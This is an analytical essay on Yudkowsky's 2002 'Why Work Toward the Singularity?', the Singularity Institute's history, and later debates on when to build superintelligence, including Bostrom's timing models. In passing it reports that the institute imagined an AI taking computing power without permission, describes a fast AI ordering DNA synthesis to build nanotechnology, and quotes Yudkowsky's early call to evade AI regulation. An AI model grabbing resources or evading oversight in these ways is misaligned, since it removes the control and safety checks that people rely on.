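# Yudkowsky's "Why Work Toward the Singularity?" and the early moral case for pursuing superintelligence

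## The essay, its date and where it can be read

"Why Work Toward the Singularity?" is a short 2002 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), argues that people should work to create minds smarter than their own because of the good such minds could do. He writes that nobody can set an upper limit on that good, but that people can identify problems a smarter mind could probably solve, and that those problems are part of what is at stake.

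The essay appeared on the website of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky incorporated it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On their tax form, the founders gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to people as it grows more capable.

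Yudkowsky (1999) had already proposed such an institution in *The Plan to Singularity*, which set out the technologies and resources he thought necessary. Since March 1999 he had run a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who think the Singularity desirable and work to bring it about. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More asked him whether the new institute's purpose was to research the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, quotes his answer: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at reasoning, planning and invention.

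### What the institute meant by the Singularity

The institute defined the Singularity narrowly, as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", on a companion page to the essay, which a blogger later reposted as *What is the Singularity?* (2010). Any route to that intelligence would count. People mentioned AI most, but the others included genetic engineering, direct links between brains and computers, and a brain scan detailed enough for a computer to emulate. On this definition the Singularity is an event, and creating a single mind well beyond the human range is enough for it to have happened.

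One older idea behind the institute's definition of the Singularity comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he suggested that a machine might some day be clever enough to improve its own intelligence. The improved machine would then find further improvements to make, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The institute expected an explosion to follow the Singularity but did not make it part of the definition.

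The other idea came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who supplied the name. Vinge thought that our model of the future breaks down once it contains minds smarter than ours, just as physicists' models break down at the centre of a black hole. He made this comparison in *Omni* magazine in 1983, but its origin puzzled a commenter on LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. In the thread *FAI FAQ draft: What is the Singularity?*, the commenter pointed out that Vinge's well-known 1993 article, *Technological Singularity*, doesn't mention black holes, and that Wikipedia's source for crediting him with the comparison was the institute's own page, which cites nothing. The 1993 article is closer to the institute's view in another respect, because it treats the Singularity as something preceded by symptoms, such as machines taking over higher- and higher-level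 jobs.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was meanwhile popularizing a different sense of "Singularity". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology improves exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He expects machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence during this growth. The Singularity, in his sense, is the resulting change, so fast and deep that it is a rupture in human history.

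Yudkowsky thought this was a different idea. In June 2002, a few months before the essay appeared, he described in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2002) two remarks by Kurzweil that had baffled him. In an online chat with Vinge, Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said the Singularity would not start to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. On another occasion, Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up the development of technology. Kurzweil replied that they were one more reason to expect Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to stay on course. Yudkowsky could make sense of these remarks only by supposing that Kurzweil saw smarter minds as another manufactured product that would not change the pace of invention. He concluded that Kurzweil's Singularity was just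 "the ordinary progress of technology".

The quarrel also had a practical side, which accounts for the words "Work Toward" in the essay's title. If the curves guarantee the outcome, nobody has to do anything. Yudkowsky complained that whenever someone suggested an action that would improve the odds of a good Singularity, Kurzweil took it as an admission that things might go wrong otherwise, and argued back. This is a hostile account by someone with a rival programme to promote. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher to whom Yudkowsky was replying, believed that Kurzweil did want to nudge events in a better direction. Still, part of Yudkowsky's account fits what Kurzweil says about himself. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil explains that he began studying technology trends because inventors fail when their timing is off, and he compares inventing to surfing, where the wave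 is coming anyway and the skill lies in catching it.

Kurzweil's usage of "Singularity" spread, and Yudkowsky eventually advised readers on his personal website to "forget the word", which had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" since the institute's founding. He added that his own kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's Law.

### The companion page

The essay assumes that smarter-than-human intelligence is possible and that its arrival would matter more than other inventions. The institute argued for this on the companion page. Its argument starts from the premise that all technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence improves the source of further technology, and smarter minds will be better at building still smarter ones. The clearest example is an AI rewriting its own source code. People with brain-computer interfaces who design the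 next generation of interfaces would improve themselves in the same way, though more slowly at first.

The essay then gives some figures about speed. The fastest human neurons carry signals at 150 metres per second, and light is two million times faster. Most neurons can fire at most 200 times a second, while a 2 GHz chip completes two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. The institute concluded that a million-fold speed-up should at least be physically possible. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a subjective year every 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates to the present in under twenty-two hours.

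The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how fast a program with human abilities would run. A chip's clock rate limits how quickly its parts can switch, and the brain makes up for its slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once (a hundred trillion synapses, by the page's own estimate). The institute half conceded this in a joke about writing software for 200 Hz processors, which would need massive parallelism to do anything in real time. The figure of 31 seconds for a year of thinking therefore describes what physics allows, and gives no date or likelihood for any actual machine.

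The institute thought speed "comparatively unimportant" beside quality of mind, but easier to talk about, since anyone can see that a transistor is faster than a neuron. It illustrated quality of mind by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large, with prefrontal areas six times as large, yet the two species share 98.4% of their DNA. The remaining 1.6% of three billion base pairs is 48 million pairs. At two bits per pair, the extra "software" that turns a chimp into a human is at most twelve million bytes. The institute added that there is no sign that each evolutionary step was harder than the one before, since the intervals between large developments in our ancestry seem to have shortened.

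The comparison is very strong evidence that a small change in design can have a huge effect. The institute also wanted it to support the claim that smarter minds may be no harder to build than faster ones, but it supports that claim much less well, because a small change can still be hard to find. A large team can take many years to write twelve megabytes of good software, and evolution took about five million years to produce the twelve megabytes in this comparison.

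The page also makes an argument about timing that readers of Kurzweil would not have seen. The institute argued that a new AI might get hundreds or thousands of times its original hardware without waiting for better chips, because it could buy or rent computing power on the internet or take it without permission ("less formal absorption", in the page's phrase). This was a reply to writers who supposed that after the first human-level AI, the world would wait a few years for Moore's Law to produce minds two or four times as fast. The argument shows that the step from human level to far beyond it need not depend on the pace of chip development, though it doesn't show that extra hardware would make the AI proportionally smarter.

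The institute declined to guess what would come after the Singularity. It argued that people in the fifteenth century could not have predicted the twentieth, even though their brains were the same as ours, and that improving minds themselves would create a far larger gap. This position is in tension with an essay about the Singularity's benefits, and Yudkowsky addresses that in the essay by naming the least that a smarter mind could be expected to do.

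### Date and author

The essay went online on or shortly before 1 October 2002, though it is sometimes dated to about 2001. On that day Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, told a mailing list that "a large amount of new content has just gone live" on the institute's website. First on his list are "What is the Singularity?" and "Why Work Toward the Singularity". He says they replace an outdated page, "An Introduction to the Singularity", which the institute had taken offline. Timelines also records a "major new site upgrade" on that day, citing the institute's own news page. The 2001 date may come from the older introduction, which covered some of the same ground in the institute's first two years.

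The wording of the companion page fits the later date. It refers readers to "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a long paper on the theory of mind design, and Yudkowsky announced the draft of that paper only on 7 April 2002. The page also uses 2 GHz as the current speed of a computer chip. He may still have drafted the essay earlier and held it back for the new site, but the announcement establishes when the public could first read it.

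It also shows that the other new pages included a list of frequently asked questions, twelve short introductions to subjects such as nanotechnology and activism, and an appeal titled "Why Small Donations Matter". Yudkowsky had just turned 23. He was writing for visitors who might give money or time, and the essay makes most sense as an answer to the first question they would ask.

Yudkowsky very likely wrote the essay, though the evidence is indirect. The essay is written as "we", meaning the institute, and the writer begins by disclaiming any right to speak for everyone who cares about the Singularity, or even for the institute's own volunteers and donors. In his announcement, Yudkowsky describes the essay as new content on the site but does not say who wrote it. The main evidence for his authorship is the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a draft outline with a reading list, which puts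 the essay and its companion under "Other Yudkowsky material". The wiki's editors belonged to the community that had grown up around his writing and were in a good position to know. The companion page also supports this somewhat, because the paper on levels of organization that it calls "our" paper is his. The institute had few other candidates in 2002, as Tyler Emerson and Michael Anissimov did not become its executive director and advocacy director until 2004. Colleagues may have edited the text.

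### Surviving copies

The essay's original website no longer exists. In June 2012 the institute began redirecting singinst.org to singularity.org, and early in 2013, after changing its name, it moved again to intelligence.org. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) presents the new design as a sign that the organisation had turned from "movement-building" to technical research. The essay, which urges the public to work toward the Singularity, is a clear example of movement-building. By August 2013 a different organisation, Singularity University, was running singularity.org, so old links through that address were no longer useful either.

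The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of past web pages, has captures of singinst.org going back to 14 September 2000. The best place to start looking for the full text is in the captures from October 2002 to June 2012, between the essay's publication and the first redirect.

The companion page is easier to find because a blog reposted it on 21 November 2010. That copy still gives 2 GHz as the current chip speed, eight years on, which suggests that the institute had done little to update the text. The site also carried another account of the Singularity, which the blogger Nova (2004) copied out that April in *The Singularity Institute*. In that account, humanity will pass the upper limit on intelligence "in the next few years or decades", and the institute is "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Its definition of the Singularity is substantially the same as the companion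 page's, but the companion page has neither the forecast nor the statement of purpose.

The essay's long opening paragraph survives in a quotation from October 2009. The institute had put the essay on the suggested reading list for that year's Singularity Summit, its annual conference, held in New York on 3 and 4 October. A blogger recommending the event quoted the paragraph as a sample. Seven years after publication, the institute was still offering the essay to newcomers as an introduction to its cause. It could have revised the opening before 2009, so the quotation may not match the original text.

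## The argument from what greater intelligence could solve

Yudkowsky gives his main argument in the essay's opening paragraph, in a loose and conversational form. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Human problems yield to intelligence. People have farming, medicine and electric power because somebody worked out how to do these things.
2. Nobody can set an upper bound on what a smarter-than-human mind could do.
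3. People can set a lower bound. If they can see how to solve a problem with more or faster intelligence of the human kind, a smarter mind can probably solve it too.
4. Some of the worst problems people face are of this kind.
5. So the solution of those problems is part of what is at stake in the Singularity.

Yudkowsky takes the first and fourth steps for granted in the opening paragraph. The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because people can lose what is at stake as well as win it.

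### Franklin and the missing upper bound

Yudkowsky compares asking which problems a superintelligence will solve to asking Benjamin Franklin in the 1700s to predict electronic circuitry, computers and AI from his experiments with electricity. He argues that any limit we propose could turn out to have "a simple workaround" that we can't see because our civilization is too young or our species isn't intelligent enough.

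Franklin's case shows that a well-informed person can miss nearly everything a discovery will lead to. But Yudkowsky chose it knowing that electricity turned out to matter. In 1784 Franklin sat on a French royal commission that examined "animal magnetism", the invisible fluid with which Franz Mesmer supposedly cured the sick. Mesmer's supporters could also have said that nobody knew the limits of what it might do, but the commission found no sign that it existed. Not knowing the limits of something is not, by itself, a reason to expect great things from it.

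We may also know one limit. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Kurzweil's 2005 book, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to the idea that future AIs would be as far beyond our comprehension as we are beyond a dog's. He points out that computing power has a kind of ceiling, because past some threshold every machine can simulate every other, only faster or slower. If a mind ran ten thousand times as fast as ours, we could still understand history by "playing it in extreme slow motion". This is a good reply to talk of unimaginable minds, but it limits the practical consequences very little, since a person would need ten thousand years to retrace one year of the machine's thinking.

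### A worked example of the lower bound

Yudkowsky uses the lower bound to name problems a superintelligence could solve, without claiming to know how it thinks. The Franklin example alone would have given him nothing definite to offer his readers.

Suppose biologists agree that a thousand good researchers would find a cure for a currently incurable disease in fifty years. That is 50,000 years of one person's work, which a single mind would get through in about eighteen days at the million-fold speed that the institute thought physically possible. A mind of ordinary human quality could therefore find the cure if it were fast enough, and a smarter one should do at least as well. Yudkowsky allows that the smarter mind might use a different method from the biologists', or solve the problem as a special case of something more general, such as learning to repair any damaged cell.

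The example assumes that the new mind can at least match the whole imagined team. By the institute's definition, one person with a brain implant who thought well beyond the human range would count as the Singularity, yet that person could not do a thousand people's work. The lower bound holds only if the new minds are very fast, are very numerous, or improve themselves until they outclass the team. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the expectation of rapid self-improvement lack sufficient support. His objection does not rule out speed or numbers, since a program that matches one good researcher can run on as many computers as its owners can afford.

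Mathematics comes closest to a fair test of the argument, because mathematicians need little besides time to think. In mid-2025, AI systems made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that by early December 2026, AIs and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

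So more and better thinking solved problems that had been open for decades, much as the lower-bound argument predicts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to a model, which got results on 372 of them, using about three hours of ordinary computing for each. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. It got no results on the other nine-tenths of the 4,000 at the first attempt.

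In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of these results. He expects some uses to emerge once mathematicians understand the new ideas well enough to apply them elsewhere, which is one reason he wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the work.

### Bananas and "So what?"

Yudkowsky was uneasy about measuring superintelligence by the problems it would solve. He writes that some of the specific answers "seem almost disrespectful" to its potential, because human intelligence is more than an effective way for apes to obtain bananas. He adds that modern agriculture is nonetheless very effective at producing bananas, and that advanced nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules, might let people produce a million tons of them on a whim.

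He describes this as ordinary material technology "pushed to the limit". It gives people more of what they already want, but someone who owns the million tons of bananas can still ask "So what?" He thinks greater intelligence is different because becoming smarter may also enable people to answer that question.

This is the most ambitious claim in the paragraph, and the lower-bound argument doesn't support it. That argument covers problems where we can see how more human thinking would produce a solution. For more than two thousand years, philosophers have asked what makes a life worth living, and nobody can describe the work that a thousand more of them would have to do to answer the question. The hope that a smarter mind will succeed rests on the lack of an upper bound, so it is a hope about things we cannot foresee.

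Yudkowsky had already tried to treat a smaller part of the question as a design problem. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (January 2002), he considered how beings able to redesign their own minds could avoid boredom. Such a being might look closely at its own workings and find them mechanical and predictable. He proposed that the being redesign itself so that predictability at the lowest level caused no boredom at the highest. This would keep the being interested, but it could presumably make itself interested in anything, even bananas, so the proposal left open what deserves its interest.

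### Problems that need more than thought

The worked example treated fifty years of medical research as fifty years of thinking, but researchers spend much of that time waiting for cells to grow, animals to age and patients to get better or worse. If waiting takes up half of the fifty years, a mind that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in about thirteen minutes, and the project would still take twenty-five years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took.

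Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital money, made a related objection from his experience with evolutionary algorithms, which improve a design by testing many variants and keeping the best. These programs learn about the real world only as far as their simulation of it is accurate. Engineers can simulate an electric circuit well, but most of their other simulations are badly incomplete. Szabo noted that John Koza, after about twenty years in the field, had produced around twenty useful inventions, largely in the parts of electronics that are easy to simulate. He expected machines to improve a great deal in areas that people can simulate and much less elsewhere, without any runaway growth in intelligence. He also doubted that general intelligence exists, and thought that if it did, specialized machines would beat it in the market.

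The best reply to both points is that waiting time isn't fixed, because a smarter scientist runs fewer useless experiments and learns more from each result. In a short talk in 2007, Yudkowsky imagined a very fast AI that works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes the protein, and has full molecular nanotechnology a few days later. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since made protein structures far easier to predict, but nanotechnology did not follow within days or years. AlphaFold is a narrow tool that could not have planned the remaining steps, so the scenario is still possible, but predicting structures was evidently a smaller part of the difficulty than the scenario implied.

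Survey evidence supports the objection, at least for the AI scientists use now. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, and the bottleneck moved to physical experiments and validation. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted to a later stage over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Hall that people can check a proof against formal rules, but have to make a protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system to learn what it does. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI.

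The companies that build these systems see the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) lists validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of the scientists surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but warns that gains in some tasks may have little effect while other essential tasks remain slow.

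Szabo's forecast about where machines would improve fits this evidence fairly well, and his forecast about specialization fits only in part. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general language models for writing, coding and analysis, and specialized models for prediction and simulation. But the OpenAI results cover most broad areas of mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a future of narrow machines.

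Other problems already have solutions. Aaronson describes a world where technology is often powerless against the most basic problems and "millions continue to die for trivial reasons". If a child dies of a disease with a cheap, well-known cure, more invention may seem unlikely to help. A defender of the essay can answer that invention sometimes removes the obstacle to delivery. A vaccine that needs no refrigeration, for instance, reaches villages that a weak health service can't supply with the old one. Yudkowsky also counts social skill as part of intelligence, so a smarter mind might be better at negotiating with a government that blocks delivery. But a mind that can persuade any government is safe only if it has the right goals.

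### Could and would

The lower-bound argument is about what a superintelligence would be able to do. To show that people would benefit, it also needs the premise that the new mind will want to solve the problems people care about, or that people will be able to make it do so. Without that premise, Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can set an upper bound on the *impact* of superintelligence is not reassuring either, because it applies to the damage a superintelligence could do as well as the cures it could find.

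In April 2006, a commenter named Kip pointed out the missing condition in a comment on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog about extending healthy life. Kip thought the institute was far too confident of a good outcome and, as evidence, quoted several sentences from the essay that contained no condition, including one that gives the institute's mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity".

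Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, replied that the purpose was to research whether Friendly AI was viable and, if it was, to create it. He wrote that the institute was not confident of a favourable outcome and that some of its web pages were four or five years out of date. He suggested reading "Friendly AI" wherever the essay had "Singularity", but Kip tried this and still found no "if" in the essay.

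Kip was right about the sentences he quoted, but other parts of the essay make it read less like a promise. Yudkowsky writes in the opening of "making the right choices for the right reasons", and the mission statement that Kip quoted continues with a call for the projects that finally bring about the Singularity to act in full awareness of the implications. Yudkowsky evidently thought that people could get it wrong, though a newcomer couldn't learn from either passage what that would look like.

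The banana example suggests another way to fill the gap. If a smarter mind could answer "So what?", it would know what was worth doing and might then do it. This assumes that knowing what is good moves a mind to act on it, which Yudkowsky had begun to doubt before he wrote the essay. The assumption is easier to accept for a person with an enhanced brain, who starts out with human concerns, than for an AI built from scratch.

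### Religion and distraction

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeated a joke that it was "the rapture for nerds". He complained that scientists and engineers should be working on the world's real problems, such as poverty, climate change and AIDS, instead of indulging in escapist fantasies.

A hope can resemble a religious one and still be correct, so the comparison does not refute any step of the argument. It also fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky, whose essay describes the Singularity as "something that we can actually go out and do", whereas the Rapture comes whatever people do. Horgan later recalled, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was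 a disciple of Kurzweil. The charge still has some merit, because Yudkowsky appeals to his readers' "sense of being present at a critical moment in history", and people who enjoy that feeling have a motive to examine the argument less critically.

The complaint about distraction is about how to divide effort. Aaronson made a milder version of it, suggesting that people might spread the Enlightenment to the rest of the world before uploading their brains to computers. A commenter on his post, Mitchell Porter, answered that humanity can't do these things one after the other and has to divide the labour. Aaronson had already conceded most of this, saying he saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the Singularity, just as a few should worry about asteroids.

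Aaronson and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about how long human-level AI would take. If forced to guess, Aaronson would have said many more centuries or millennia, and he preferred to work on easier questions that people would have to answer first. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have made Aaronson's estimate look much too long.

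In the essay, however, Yudkowsky writes that there should ideally be a Singularity movement about as large as the environmentalist movement. A movement of that size would draw money and talent away from the causes on Horgan's list, and those causes would benefit in return only if the new minds were willing to help.

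## The argument from the cost of delay

The institute wanted to accelerate the arrival of superintelligence, and the simplest reason for haste is the number of people who die in the meantime. In 2002, roughly 55 million of the world's 6.2 billion people died, or about 150,000 a day. If a beneficial superintelligence ended nearly all death, bringing it forward by a year would save some 55 million people, and bringing it forward by an hour would save about 6,000. A small charity would be unlikely to do as much good in any other way.

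### How much risk a year is worth

A group that finishes a year sooner has a year less to make its AI safe, which may raise the chance of disaster. If that disaster would kill everyone, each extra percentage point of risk means, on average, 62 million deaths, or one per cent of the 2002 population. Finishing a year sooner would save 55 million lives, so an increase of about 0.9 percentage points in the risk of extinction would cancel the gain.

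Current figures give a similar result. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which now includes data for 2025, puts that year's deaths at 63 million and the world population at around 8.2 billion. On these numbers, reaching superintelligence a year sooner breaks even if it raises the risk of extinction by about 0.77 percentage points. For a month, the figure is about 0.06.

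By this argument, someone who thinks that a superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that another year of safety work would lower this to 18%, should wait. They should hurry if they think the year would only lower the risk from 1% to 0.9%.

The calculation assumes that success ends nearly all death at once. New medicines take time to test and deliver, and if success prevented only half of all deaths in the first year, the break-even point would fall by half. The calculation also counts the lives saved as if success were certain. If there is a 20% chance of failure anyway, the year's gain is only 80% likely, and the break-even point drops to about 0.6 points. A failure that left some people alive, however, would make haste easier to justify.

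The death-rate argument also counts each life equally, although most of the people who die in a given year are old. This is reasonable if a superintelligence could make old people young again, since an 85-year-old would then lose about as much by dying before it arrived as a child would. If it could only cure diseases one by one, the 85-year-old would lose a few years, while the average person would lose several decades to extinction. The argument is therefore much stronger if rejuvenation is possible.

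### Future generations

The break-even calculation leaves out people not yet born. *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts from an argument for haste that looks overwhelming. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

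Bostrom then argues that people who care about those lives should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades of delay that people could realistically cause would lose only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, avoiding a year's delay justifies about one ten-millionth of a percentage point of extra risk. When only present people count, it justifies 0.77 points, nearly eight million times as much.

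This holds even if humanity never settles other galaxies. If humanity stayed on Earth for another million years, with ten billion people alive at a time, each living a hundred years, there would be a hundred trillion future lives. Saving 63 million people now would then justify less than 0.0001 percentage points of extra risk.

The argument depends on whether failing to create a happy person is a loss in the way that a death is. On a "person-affecting" view it isn't, because outcomes matter only for people who exist or will exist anyway, and extinction is bad because of what it does to them. Bostrom considered this view in the same paper. He thought there was at least a small chance that some people then alive would live to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology for an enormously long time. They would need the technology to arrive before they died, so a person-affecting utilitarian has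 to balance speed against safety, whereas a utilitarian who counts all future people should always choose safety.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026) returned to that balance and worked it out in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, responding to calls for a halt to AI development, including one from Yudkowsky. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He finds this comparison more accurate than Russian roulette, which people calling for a halt sometimes use.

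His first model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life expectancy, the limit is 33%.

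The 97% figure shows how much the promise of a very long life can outweigh, but hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never. In the second model people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results, among others:

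| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly reductions in risk are proportional, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research reduces the risk very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it does so very quickly, a short delay is enough.

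Some of the results are very sensitive to the assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 142 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once.

The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of eight months. Using real death rates and allowing for the ageing of people now alive raises that to roughly ten years. This correction doesn't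 change the 97% figure, which depends only on the two life expectancies, but it makes the case for a quick launch considerably weaker than the table suggests.

Bostrom's practical advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a third model, in which the pace of safety research varies. He expects this research to be fastest just after developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years and the risk starts at 20%. The best plan is to reach AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for about 16 months before deploying it.

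The plan works only if somebody can pause at that point. Bostrom writes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. A company that stopped for 16 months would lose its lead long before the pause ended, so the plan seems to need an agreement between competitors or governments. He thinks such agreements could go wrong in many ways, such as by driving the work to less scrupulous countries or turning a short pause into a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

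### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks that nobody should build a superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

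Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a hospital the patient decides whether to have an operation, but in the model a planner decides for everyone by adding up years of healthy life. The sum leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world to carry on. Bostrom replied that he saw the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible view, but a part worth examining separately. He added that some people want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry.

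The commenters disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste, where governments plan decades or centuries ahead. Another cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not think extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Both could be right, since people can care about the future, but less than Bostrom's earlier paper would require. Even modest concern matters here, because there may be so many future people.

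Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. In the simplest model this is nearly true. Any plan with more than a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life would be worth a 97% chance of extinction. Earlier generations had no plan that good, so the model would not have justified the gamble, but many people will see the odds it accepts as a reason to reject it.

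The model also leaves out some possible outcomes. A commenter called cousin_it pointed out that a superintelligence might do worse than kill people, for instance by letting a few powerful people keep everyone else in permanent servitude. When someone replied that nobody would need human servants once machines were better at everything, cousin_it answered that powerful people also enjoy dominance for its own sake. If such outcomes are at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower than the model implies.

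Others asked why Bostrom compared superintelligence mainly with doing nothing, when doctors might learn to slow ageing without it. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow so far. His paper gives the example of a breakthrough expected to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to be alive in 50 years, and it might make sense to spend those years on safety. Funding ageing research could therefore save some of the same lives as building superintelligence sooner, without adding to the risk from AI.

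### Outracing other technologies

The death-rate argument treats the world without superintelligence as safe from extinction. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued for haste because he thought the world was not safe. He considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and AI the best candidate for preventing this. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005, and warned that people could not count on being able to wait until 2020.

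Yudkowsky aimed to create at least one mind powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe. He proposed to start with a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. Because he saw the work as a race, he regarded regulation as a threat. He wanted supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI research and, if that failed, to evade the rules by moving the project to Australia or even China if necessary.

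The deadline was wrong, since nobody had built nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity by 2020, and nobody has since. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, writing that both technologies might well develop more slowly. Humanity's survival is weak evidence that the danger was small, because nobody would be here to discuss it otherwise. But the absence of the weapons is good evidence that a group hurrying to finish by 2010 would have given up safety work for a race that hadn't started.

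The general argument could still be right about some other technology, such as engineered viruses. That depends on how two risks compare, which *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) makes explicit. People face a background risk every year they wait, and a one-off risk when they deploy the AI. Suppose the AI would have a 20% chance of causing extinction if people deployed it today and a 10% chance in ten years, and that success would remove all other threats. Deploying it today would give humanity an 80% chance of survival, while waiting would give a 90% chance multiplied by the chance of surviving the ten years. Waiting is safer unless the other dangers pose a combined extinction risk above about 1.2% a year.

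Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, which suggests that developers may not wait as long as would be good for everyone else.

Some of the background danger may come from AI itself. Bostrom expects that systems just short of AGI could help people make new biological weapons or could set off a major war. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist. It is also a reason not to hurry towards them, because faster progress brings these dangers forward along with the benefits.

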